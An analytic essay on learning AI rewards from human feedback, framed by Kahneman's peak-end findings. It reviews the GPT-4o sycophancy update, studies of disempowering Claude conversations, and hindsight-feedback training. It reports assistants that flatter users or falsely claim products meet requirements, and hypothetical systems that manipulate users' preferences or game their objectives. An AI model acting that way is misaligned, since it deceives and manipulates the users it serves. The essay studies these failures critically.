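However, both peak-end explanations fit every reading on the dial. They differ about whether the volunteer wants a small total or a mild peak and end, and a reading of 8.5 at the fortieth second doesn't support one over the other. As with Alice, the observer has the numbers but still has to decide what role they play in what the person wants.

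A machine could also learn from interventions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 occasions on which 120 users stopped a robot and corrected it. The robot's behaviour beforehand was especially useful for predicting when people would step in, and the correction itself was especially useful for inferring their goal. One of Wang's models, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then worsen until the person intervenes. However, these users were acting during an episode, not judging it afterwards. A volunteer who pulled his hand out after 75 seconds would be making a similar correction, but the experiment's instructions ruled that out, so a machine that learned only from the final choices would have no such evidence.

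Momentary ratings also vary for reasons that are hard to identify. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 evaluators gave real-time feedback while an artificial agent performed three game-like tasks. They rated nearly identical stretches of behaviour very differently at different moments, which the paper considers strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight people often gave different ratings to recorded stretches that earned similar rewards in the task, and interprets this as a sign that people have preferences the built-in reward misses. The findings are not quite equivalent, since stretches that earn similar rewards can look very different. Still, *Pref-GUIDE* attributes the variation to error and the 2026 paper attributes it to values, and the ratings alone cannot establish either explanation.

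Some moment-by-moment records of emotion also depend on memory, because people make them afterwards while watching a replay. *PREFAB* (2026), which proposes a way for people to label their own emotions with less effort, cites evidence that peak-end bias strongly affects such labels.

### Looped videos

One response is to change how people make the comparison. Bewley and Lecue showed participants two short, looping videos side by side with no time limit, so that people could review every part many times. They hoped this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect". They collected comparisons from 62 people in an online survey and also had one person give feedback while an agent was learning. The method worked well on some simulated tasks and failed on others. One failure occurred because the method assigned credit evenly across each episode. Successful trips by a simulated car had mostly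 gone straight ahead, so the method learned to reward staying on that line, even when the goal was behind the car.

Looping is a sensible precaution, and it resembles the side-by-side display that made people choose the shorter profile. But it favours the judgement of someone who inspects a whole episode over that of someone who remembers it, so a designer who uses it is choosing which judgement should count. It also works only for things people can judge by watching.

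### Rewards that depend on history

Other researchers collect preferences in the ordinary way but change the model of how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested whether people's choices between two stretches of behaviour depend on anything besides summed reward. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the value of the situations at the start and end of each stretch still influenced the choices. The value of a situation depends on what can be achieved from there, so this influence is different from a preference for pleasant endings. Both cold-water trials, for example, leave the volunteer in much the same position, with his hand out of the water, however painful the last moments were.

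*Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, Σ wₜrₜ, in which both the rewards and the weights can depend on earlier events. This model could represent the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the worst moment and half on the last. But it would not show whether other moments get little weight because people care little about them or because they forget them.

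*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward at each step depend on a hidden state h, which accumulates information over the episode. The peak-end rule also fits this form if h records the worst pain so far and the current pain, and each step's reward is the change in −(worst + current)/2. The rewards then add up to the final peak-end score. Between seconds 60 and 90 that score rises from −8.5 to −6.45, and multiplying the gain by 0.71 and dividing by 30 gives +0.048 per second. The additive model gives the same figure, but here the reward is for pain decreasing, so it stops when the water stops getting warmer.

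Early and colleagues tested their approach on five simulated tasks. In one, treasure was worth nothing unless the agent had already collected a key, and the model received only the agent's position. A model that treated steps as independent had a mean squared error of 7.76 in predicting scores for whole episodes, compared with 0.39 for their preferred model. A program generated the scores, so the results show that the method can recover a dependence on history, but not that it can recover one from human judgments.

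Early and colleagues also describe how a company might use such a model. A holiday-planning agent could learn from customers' star ratings that peaks and endings matter most, and concentrate time and money on those moments to get better ratings. In a footnote, they ask whether an agent should maximise reward with the bias included or removed, and leave the question to others. They argue that the machine has to model the bias in either case. That is true, but the machine learns the combined effect of values and bias from the ratings, so anyone who wants to remove the bias must first decide which part of the model represents it.

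### Scoring whole episodes

A machine can also learn from one verdict on a whole episode, with no rewards for individual steps. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that receives only "good" or "bad" at the end of each episode. The probability of "good" depends on a weighted sum of the episode's features, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The best behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

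Chatterji and colleagues proved a bound on the learner's total shortfall from the best possible behaviour that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode. If the features included the worst moment and the last one, the learner could discover the peak-end rule from the labels. But finding the best behaviour may take too much computation, and their more efficient version requires features that add up across steps, which excludes the worst moment.

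In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) replace the two labels with a score with several levels and prove a similar guarantee. To keep the computation manageable in practice, they consider only behaviour that depends on the current situation alone. A machine limited in this way could not adjust the ending of a procedure to how painful the earlier part had been unless its description of the current situation included that history.

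Both guarantees define success by the scores people give. If someone scores a painful episode after it ends, the score reflects remembered utility, and the machine gets better at producing episodes that people remember as less bad. It would learn to choose the longer cold-water trial without estimating how the person felt at any moment during it.

### A peak bias in the learner

Even if the machine had the right rewards, it could misjudge their total value. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (June 2026), Veselý, Todorov and colleagues reported that a small neural network came to overvalue a path with one large reward. Their task offers two paths of ten steps each. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others. If each step counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak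 path 12.81.

The network had 16 hidden units and trained for 1,000 episodes. After each step, it compared the reward with its prediction and corrected its estimates. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controlled how far each correction reached back to earlier steps. With λ between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network gave the peak path a higher value than the steady one. Veselý and colleagues explain that an unexpectedly large reward causes a large correction, which changes connections that the network also uses for its other estimates. The bias disappeared when they switched from plain gradient descent to RMSprop, a training method that scales down corrections when recent ones have been large.

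They present this as an explanation of the peak-end rule in people, but one small task is not enough to support that. They did not vary the ending separately, and their formula gives much less weight to errors at later steps. At λ = 0.3, an error at the last step counts about one fifty-thousandth as much as an error at the first, so the reward of 6 at the end can have had little influence. The reward of 10 may have had more influence partly because it came early, not only because it was large. The task also contained no pain. The results also don't support the claim that rational value estimation requires methods like RMSprop, because the reversal appeared only at intermediate values of λ.

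The experiment shows that a preference for intense moments can come from the training method even when the rewards contain no such preference. Developers train most large networks with methods that scale corrections in a similar way, so this bias may be rare in practice. But if a machine trained on human ratings started to favour peaks, its developers would have to check both the ratings and the learning algorithm to find the source of the bias.

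## Ratings in the moment and later judgements of AI assistants

The AI assistants ChatGPT and Claude let users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and developers can use the ratings to train later models. It is wrong to equate these ratings with the experiencing self's judgements, or any later regret with the remembering self's.

A thumbs-up is a retrospective judgement rather than a measure of instant utility, because the user is judging the whole reply after reading it, even if only a few seconds later. To measure instant utility, someone would have to record how the user felt while reading, as the dial did for the cold-water volunteers. Later regret often has little to do with memory. A shopper who buys a television on an assistant's advice and then finds that it lacks a feature they need has learned a new fact, whereas the volunteers learned nothing new about the water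 between the trials and their choice.

A person's early and later ratings can differ because they have learned new facts, remember only parts of the episode, or now want different things. Kahneman's experiments concern memory, while most of the evidence about assistants concerns new facts. Some of the evidence about assistants does not compare judgements by the same person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

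OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its model GPT-4o for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. The updated model, fully released on 25 April 2025, was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

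Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

In this episode, users' ratings therefore conflicted with the impressions of expert testers and with OpenAI's own verdict after a few days of wider use. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares the same users' earlier and later ratings, so the episode does not show that anyone who liked the new version changed their mind.

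The two accounts also differ in how much they blame the ratings. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but the later one lists several changes, including to the model's memory and how recent its data was, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score that had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

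OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can be a poor target, because a model that learns to avoid every thumbs-down will also learn to avoid telling people things they do not want to hear.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might leave people less able to run their own lives. The paper defines a person as *disempowered* to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion or writes all of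 a user's romantic messages. An AI model classified the conversations, and in a validation test more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, and conversations about relationships had the highest rates.

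The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not theirs. Some users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". But approval remained above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

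Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than one user's earlier and later ratings, so their results don't show people enjoying a conversation and later regretting it. The fall in approval is also partly a result of the method. The researchers identified actions against a user's values largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is biased in the opposite direction, because the researchers counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of false beliefs.

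The finding that users approve of conversations with disempowering potential does not have this problem, although people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Its meaning is still uncertain. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. Someone who hates writing difficult messages, for example, may be glad of a draft and never regret sending it.

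Training also won't necessarily reproduce what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and found that selecting the ones the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering responses. The model had learned from examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which may have offset some of the users' apparent taste for disempowering responses, but its scores did not reliably favour other responses over them.

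### Feedback after the consequences

People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish the *foresight value* of an interaction from its *hindsight value*. In simplified form,

foresight value = E_b[U] and hindsight value = E_P[U],

where U is how well things turn out for the user and E is an average over the possible outcomes. The foresight value weights these outcomes by b, the user's beliefs after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value weights them by P, a forecast that an AI model can make without reading the conversation.

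Suppose a television that meets a shopper's requirement is worth 1, and one that does not is worth −1. A particular set has a 10 per cent chance of having the required resolution, but the assistant persuades the shopper that the chance is 90 per cent. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The exaggeration makes the purchase look better without improving the television, and training on immediate ratings gives an assistant an incentive to exaggerate in this way.

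Liang and colleagues therefore had an AI model simulate what happened after the user acted on the advice, and collected the rating only after the evaluator had seen the outcome. They trained small language models this way and compared them with models trained on immediate ratings. Another language model played the user and evaluator in both cases. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but the true value of the users' decisions fell. In one example, a customer needed a certain resolution, and the assistant falsely said that two products had it.

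The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each person had a requirement to meet and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

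| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

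This is the clearest of the three pieces of evidence, because the same people gave both ratings. A company that looked only at the first ratings could not have told the better assistant from the worse one. But the buyers had learned new facts by the time they gave the second rating, so a preferentist can count it as their informed preference. They resemble Harsanyi's pneumonia patient, who asked for a useless medicine because he believed it worked. The experimenters had also set each requirement themselves, so there was no doubt about what counted as a good purchase.

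Hindsight feedback would not stop volunteers from choosing the longer cold-water trial. They had already experienced both trials when they chose it, so an accurate simulation of their later opinions would reproduce that choice. Seeing the trials side by side might change their minds, but the improvement would come from the display rather than the delay before judging.

### Engagement, stated wishes and long-term effects

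Companies that recommend videos and posts faced a similar problem before AI assistants became popular. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how early recommendation systems optimised for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms later recognised that these measures often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and some systems began to optimise for retention (whether people keep coming back).

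Retention covers a longer period than a click, but it still measures what people do, which may differ from what they say they want. Paul Romer's amnesic would score well on it, because he goes back to the toaster that shocks him as often as to the one that works. Denton and colleagues write that systems built around retention often fail to reduce harms such as addiction, and can make them worse. Some platforms have tried to develop measures of well-being from what users tell them directly. But someone asked the next day about an evening of scrolling judges it from memory, and may also give the answer that sounds most respectable, so their answer, like their clicks, does not record how the evening felt.

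Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, argue that developers of AI assistants are repeating the mistake. They use the term *alignment myopia* for focusing on what users prefer immediately and neglecting what happens later. They say short-term ratings reward an assistant for saving people effort and comforting them, but with repeated use the same behaviour can weaken people's skills, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of control over their lives. They therefore recommend that developers train assistants with long-term effects in mind.

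The paper reviews existing research and adds no new data. Some of the studies it cites find harms that a satisfied user might overlook. In a year-long study, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Other research suggests that sycophantic assistants make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The paper also cites evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an assistant can make someone more confident when they have it with a person. Some of the paper's larger claims are speculative, such as the suggestion that people who learn less will also add less to shared knowledge.

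Little of this evidence bears on whether training on short-term ratings caused the harm. A doctor who stops practising a skill may lose it regardless of how developers trained the assistant. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause, and that it is hard to trace long-term outcomes to particular model behaviour. A direct test would randomly assign people to assistants that differed only in whether they were trained on immediate or delayed feedback, then track the participants for months. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. These results cast doubt on whether enjoyable conversations do lasting good, but they are not evidence of harm.

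The loss of expertise is also separate from both of the judgements Kahneman describes, how people feel in the moment and how they later remember the experience. A specialist could enjoy using the assistant every day, look back on the year with satisfaction, and still have become a worse doctor. Only a test of skill would reveal the loss, and someone would have to decide that the skill mattered more than the satisfaction.

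Denton and colleagues propose that developers collect signals about whole conversations and about effects over months or years, and balance them against immediate usefulness. They do not want a single fixed idea of long-term welfare to replace what users prefer now, and they acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They do not say how much weight each consideration should receive.

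### What developers say they aim for

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. Users would still judge the model, but at a later date. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, which gives its own staff's judgement priority over users' immediate approval.

OpenAI sets out its broader aims in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) listed the goals of empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for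 more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

The five values described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) do not include momentary satisfaction. The article quotes OpenAI's description of its foundation as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both aims are closer to what a person wants on reflection than to their pleasure in a reply, but the values alone do not determine whether an earlier or a later judgement should prevail. If a user asks for an angry message to a sister, faithfulness to intent is a reason to write it, but care might be a reason to ask first whether the user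 wants to send it tonight.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is when a user's present and future opinions are likely to differ.

Anthropic's disempowerment research puts more emphasis on a person's own values than on their satisfaction at any given moment. Anthropic says a core part of the challenge is the gap between how users perceive potentially disempowering conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. Sharma and colleagues write that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They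 suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users and that developers could train on long-term outcomes. These are ideas for further research, and reflect the researchers' hopes more than how Anthropic trains Claude.

### Is the later judgement better?

When a person's later judgement differs from their earlier one only because they know more, the later judgement is usually the better guide, and preferring it doesn't require choosing between the experiencing self and the remembering self. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and the true utility of the decision. After these users learned the outcome, their average rating fell by more than a point.

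But knowing the outcome can also distort a judgement, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Many of the users who regretted sending Claude's messages had faced rejection or a worse conflict, and some might have been happy with the same words if the reply had been warm. Training on many simulated outcomes reduces the influence of luck because lucky and unlucky results tend to average out, which can't happen with one person's regret after one message.

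Memory matters more when people judge a longer period. If a developer asked users to rate a whole month with an assistant, the assistant might learn to give one outstanding answer or end with a warm conversation. The effect could be small, since peaks and endings had only a modest influence on remembered happiness in everyday life. None of the studies of assistants measured this effect.

People may also defend what they have already done. Someone who has ended a relationship on an assistant's advice has a motive to keep believing the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret in their conversations, although the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. These users may have been rationalising, or they may have seen nothing to change their minds. In either case, waiting longer would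 not by itself produce a better judgement.

The hardest problem is that an assistant can change the values by which a user later judges it. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people's ideas of themselves shifted towards a chatbot's personality traits, mostly without their noticing. Hindsight simulation keeps the assistant from influencing the forecast of outcomes, but it does not prevent changes in the user's values. Its mathematics treats the user's preferences as fixed, and evaluators still consider the conversation when they give their rating. An assistant that gradually taught someone to prefer its company to other people's could earn that person's sincere approval whenever they were asked.

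Approval can still be informative when the person giving it has been influenced. A good music teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and their gratitude years later seems a reasonable sign that the lessons were worthwhile. But pupils generally know that the lessons are meant to change them, and they can stop going. A user whose tastes have shifted without their noticing had no chance to object, and a thumbs-up given afterwards doesn't distinguish their case from the grateful pupil's.

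## Rules for weighing the two verdicts

When a person's judgements of an episode conflict, a machine serving that person needs a rule for what to do. It could go by how the person feels at each moment, how they remember the episode, or what they want when they choose. It could also combine the first two in a weighted sum, work out what the person would want after seeing the facts, or find out which of their own judgements they want it to follow. Each of these six rules has some merit, but a capable machine would look for the easiest way to satisfy whichever rule it was given, and some of those ways are terrible.

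The cold-water trials differ by only 30 seconds of fading pain, so few people would mind much if a machine chose the wrong one. Two thought experiments make the choice more serious by removing the memory entirely.

### Pain and pleasure that nobody remembers

In the first case, a surgeon operates without anaesthetic and then gives the patient a drug that erases the memory. Ian Pollock, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2012), reports Kahneman as saying that many people, himself included, would accept such an operation. Pollock would not, and calls himself "quite protective" of his experiencing self. The economist Thomas Schelling encountered a real case when his wife was given sodium pentothal during the birth of their first child. Someone told him that the drug doesn't reduce pain but only prevents people from remembering it. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-command* (1980), Schelling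 found it strange that the prospect of pain could no longer scare him once he knew he would forget it.

Suppose the patient could instead have an anaesthetic that prevents all the pain but leaves her mildly nauseous for an hour. Without it, she would spend an hour in pain rated 14, the top of the cold-water volunteers' scale. The nausea rates 1. The anaesthetic would give her a far better experience but a slightly worse memory, because she would remember the nausea but not the pain.

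In the second thought experiment, from *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) asks people to imagine that at the end of their next holiday they will lose all their pictures and take a drug that erases all memory of it. Would they still choose the same holiday? If not, he says, their two selves are in conflict, and it is "not at all obvious" how to settle it. Suppose a tourist can spend two weeks trekking to famous ruins, which is often exhausting but normally leaves splendid memories, or two weeks by the sea, which is more pleasant hour by hour but is soon remembered only vaguely.

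Kahneman suspects that people take many holidays largely for the memories, and he finds this hard to justify. The best holiday of his life was three weeks in Antarctica. He estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes thinking about it in the following four years, and that looking through his 600 pictures would have taken another hour. Together, that is less than half a per cent of his waking time on the trip.

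People usually decide what to repeat based on how they remember it. *Living, and Thinking About It* describes a study by Wirtz and colleagues in which people's recalled enjoyment of a holiday differed substantially from what they had felt at the time. In the study, recalled enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the holiday, while their enjoyment at the time did not. We would expect this of people who can consult only their memories, so it doesn't show that they would defend the choice if they could also see a record of what they had felt.

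Cassie Mogilner Holmes and Michael Norton asked people whether they wanted experienced or remembered happiness. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they found that Westerners may favour living in the moment as a philosophy of life, but be less likely to follow it when they consider the next hour or day. Since people live hour by hour, they may end up with a different kind of happiness from the one they associate with a happy life. The same person could therefore give an AI system conflicting instructions if it asked first about a lifetime and then about this afternoon.

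### Going by experience

Under the first rule, the machine chooses the option with the highest total utility. The volunteer gets the short trial, the patient gets the anaesthetic, and the tourist goes to the sea. Memories count only through the feelings people have when they recall them.

The best argument for this rule is that a person's life consists of these moments, and someone screaming on an operating table is in pain whether or not they will remember it. A drug given afterwards cannot undo that pain. The rule also protects people when they are least able to protect themselves, since the patient cannot stop the operation or complain about it later.

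However, a machine can often improve someone's feelings more easily by changing the person than by changing their life. If it could keep its users contented on drugs for years, without boredom or withdrawal, it would have a strong reason to do so. It would also give Freud painkillers, even though he wanted a clear mind. Counting the drug's side effects does not solve this problem if nobody feels them.

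The same problem can arise without drugs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, with Russell among the co-authors, model a person whose *cognitive state* θ changes over time, partly because of what an AI system does. The state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own way of scoring events. If xₜ is what happens at step t, three of the objectives they compare are

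- real-time reward: Σ R(xₜ; θₜ), which scores each step by the person's state at that step
- final reward: Σ R(xₜ; θ_H), which scores every step by the state at the end
- initial reward: Σ R(xₜ; θ₀), which scores every step by the state at the start.

Real-time reward comes closest to the first rule, though the score a person gives an event at the time can reflect more than how it feels. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. After three steps, his total would be +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

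Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about AI systems that can permanently change someone's state. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will make the change. A recommendation system that maximises clicks has roughly this objective, because users click according to what they want at the time.

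### Going by memory

Under the second rule, the machine chooses whatever people will remember most favourably. It gives most volunteers the long trial. It withholds the patient's anaesthetic to spare her the memory of an hour's nausea. Neither holiday leaves the tourist any memory, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other, or a month away over an afternoon.

People still care a great deal about their memories. Kahneman tells of a man who listened to about 20 minutes of glorious music on a recording that ended with a dreadful screech, and who said the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replies that it ruined only the memory. That is true, but the memory was all the man had left, and he wasn't obviously wrong to mind losing it. Another reason to trust later judgements, given by Carroll and colleagues, is that people generally refine what they want over time.

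A machine could satisfy this rule by arranging better endings, such as a milder finish to every painful procedure or one wonderful evening after every dull month. If it could edit memories, it could cancel the tourist's holiday and supply a false memory of the ruins, along with matching pictures.

Carroll and colleagues describe the final-reward objective as giving a machine "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores the judgments of their earlier selves. It leaves out Bob's initial −100 and counts his final approval of having seen the first conspiracy theory, so a single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. They consider the standard method of training language models on people's comparisons similar to the final-reward objective, since people judge a response after reading it. Without special precautions, such training may reward a model for winning approval through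 flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

### Later regret as a limit

A designer could instead use later judgements to rule options out, and give the machine some other goal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a machine that tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being while staying within several limits. For the limit they call *reflective endorsement*, let τ be everything that happens over a period and θ_T the person's preferences at the end of it. D(τ; θ_T) measures retrospective dissatisfaction. It is high if the person, looking back with those final preferences, would rather have had some readily available alternative. The limit is

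D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Once dissatisfaction is below ε, the machine gains nothing by reducing it further, so it has less reason to stage endings than it would if remembered utility were its goal.

But the limit does not correct errors of memory. Most volunteers would look back on the short trial and wish they had had the longer one, so the short trial is more likely to exceed ε. A patient who has forgotten her operation will be satisfied unless somebody tells her what happened.

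Two of Kanwal and Tran's other limits are more useful here. *Epistemic integrity* means that the machine must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would count against inserting false memories of a holiday. It might even count against giving people the long trial, because the volunteers came away falsely believing that it had caused less discomfort. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the machine may shift preferences compared with some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The machine would have less freedom to produce a satisfied θ_T by changing the person.

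Even honest and uninfluenced hindsight can be a poor test of a decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about making decisions when one's values may change, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she would not exchange them for any other, and so she will have little dissatisfaction with her choice in hindsight. Yet her low dissatisfaction seems a bad reason not to wait.

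Another character, Cheragh, is considering writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. With a low enough ε, both options are inadmissible, and the machine can't advise her.

Kanwal and Tran do not set a value for ε, say how to measure dissatisfaction, or specify which parts of a person's past count as open to revision. They describe these as research questions that involve value judgements. Their formula shows where a designer must make such judgements, but a machine could not yet use it to decide how long a volunteer should keep his hand in the water.

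### Going by the preference at the time of choice

Under the third rule, the machine gives people what they want at the time of choosing. Most volunteers again get the long trial. Kahneman has his operation without anaesthetic and Pollock does not, and the tourists go wherever they like.

This rule is the closest to everyday respect for other people's decisions, and it also lets people bind themselves in advance. Russell recalls the legend of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore anything he said while listening. The sailors served him well by following the preference he had before he heard the song.

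But the "time of choice" is ambiguous when people can choose more than once. The patient agreed to the operation, but she may beg the surgeon to stop partway through. Treating her like Ulysses would mean carrying on. However, Ulysses had predicted his pleas and knew why his crew should ignore them, whereas the patient may have discovered that the pain is much worse than she imagined. If the machine always followed the latest request, it would have to untie Ulysses when he pleaded.

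A machine that controls when and how it asks could exploit this ambiguity. It could request consent in a calm moment and offer no later chance to withdraw it, while still following its instructions perfectly. It could get the volunteers to answer "long" by asking after the trials, or "stop" by asking when they had been in the water for 75 seconds.

Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter version of this rule, in which the machine scores everything that follows by the person's initial preferences. Such a machine can still have a reason to influence those preferences, because it scores better if they stay the same. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and if he later changes his mind, it will try to change it back. A therapy chatbot that learned what its user Charlie wanted while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought could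 encourage those patterns indefinitely.

The objective can even make a machine change people in ways that leave them unhappy. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and being a poet would not make him happy. An AI system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry, where he comes to hate his life and scores each further step at −10. The system will keep encouraging him anyway, because he initially wanted to be a poet.

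### Eight objectives compared

The other five objectives that Carroll and colleagues examine try to avoid these results:

- *Natural shifts* uses the preferences the person would probably have had without the machine. People's preferences can change for the worse without any machine, though, and this objective gives up on helping them do better.
- *Constrained real-time reward* forbids any influence on how preferences develop. In most of the examples, only doing nothing meets this condition.
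- *Myopic reward* considers only the next step. The machine is less capable as a result, and it still has a reason to offer clickbait, which pays off at once.
- *Privileged reward* uses one set of preferences that somebody has picked as the right one, so everything depends on that choice.
- *ParetoUD* allows the machine to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy could improve on for some of these preferences without making it worse for others.

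Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD is the safest, and for Bob it permits only inaction. The researchers assumed that the machine already has full information about every set of preferences and how each develops, so better data would not remove the difficulty. Their very simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

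A similar demand for unanimity makes the outcome of the cold-water case depend entirely on which trial somebody scheduled, which is odd because the schedule has nothing to do with the volunteer. If the short trial is the default, adding 30 seconds would improve the memory but worsen the experience, so the two judgements conflict and the machine leaves the trial as it is. If the long trial is the default, shortening it would improve the experience but worsen the memory, so the machine again does nothing.

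### A weighted sum

The fourth rule avoids this deadlock by letting a large gain on one side outweigh a small loss on the other. Pettigrew has worked out the most detailed version, for people whose values change over time. In Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that when he faces such a decision he should treat himself as a collective of different selves, not as a single unified person. If those selves value an outcome at U₁, U₂ and so on, its overall value is

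U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where the weights α add up to 1. The person then averages over the possible outcomes in the usual way, using the probabilities they currently believe.

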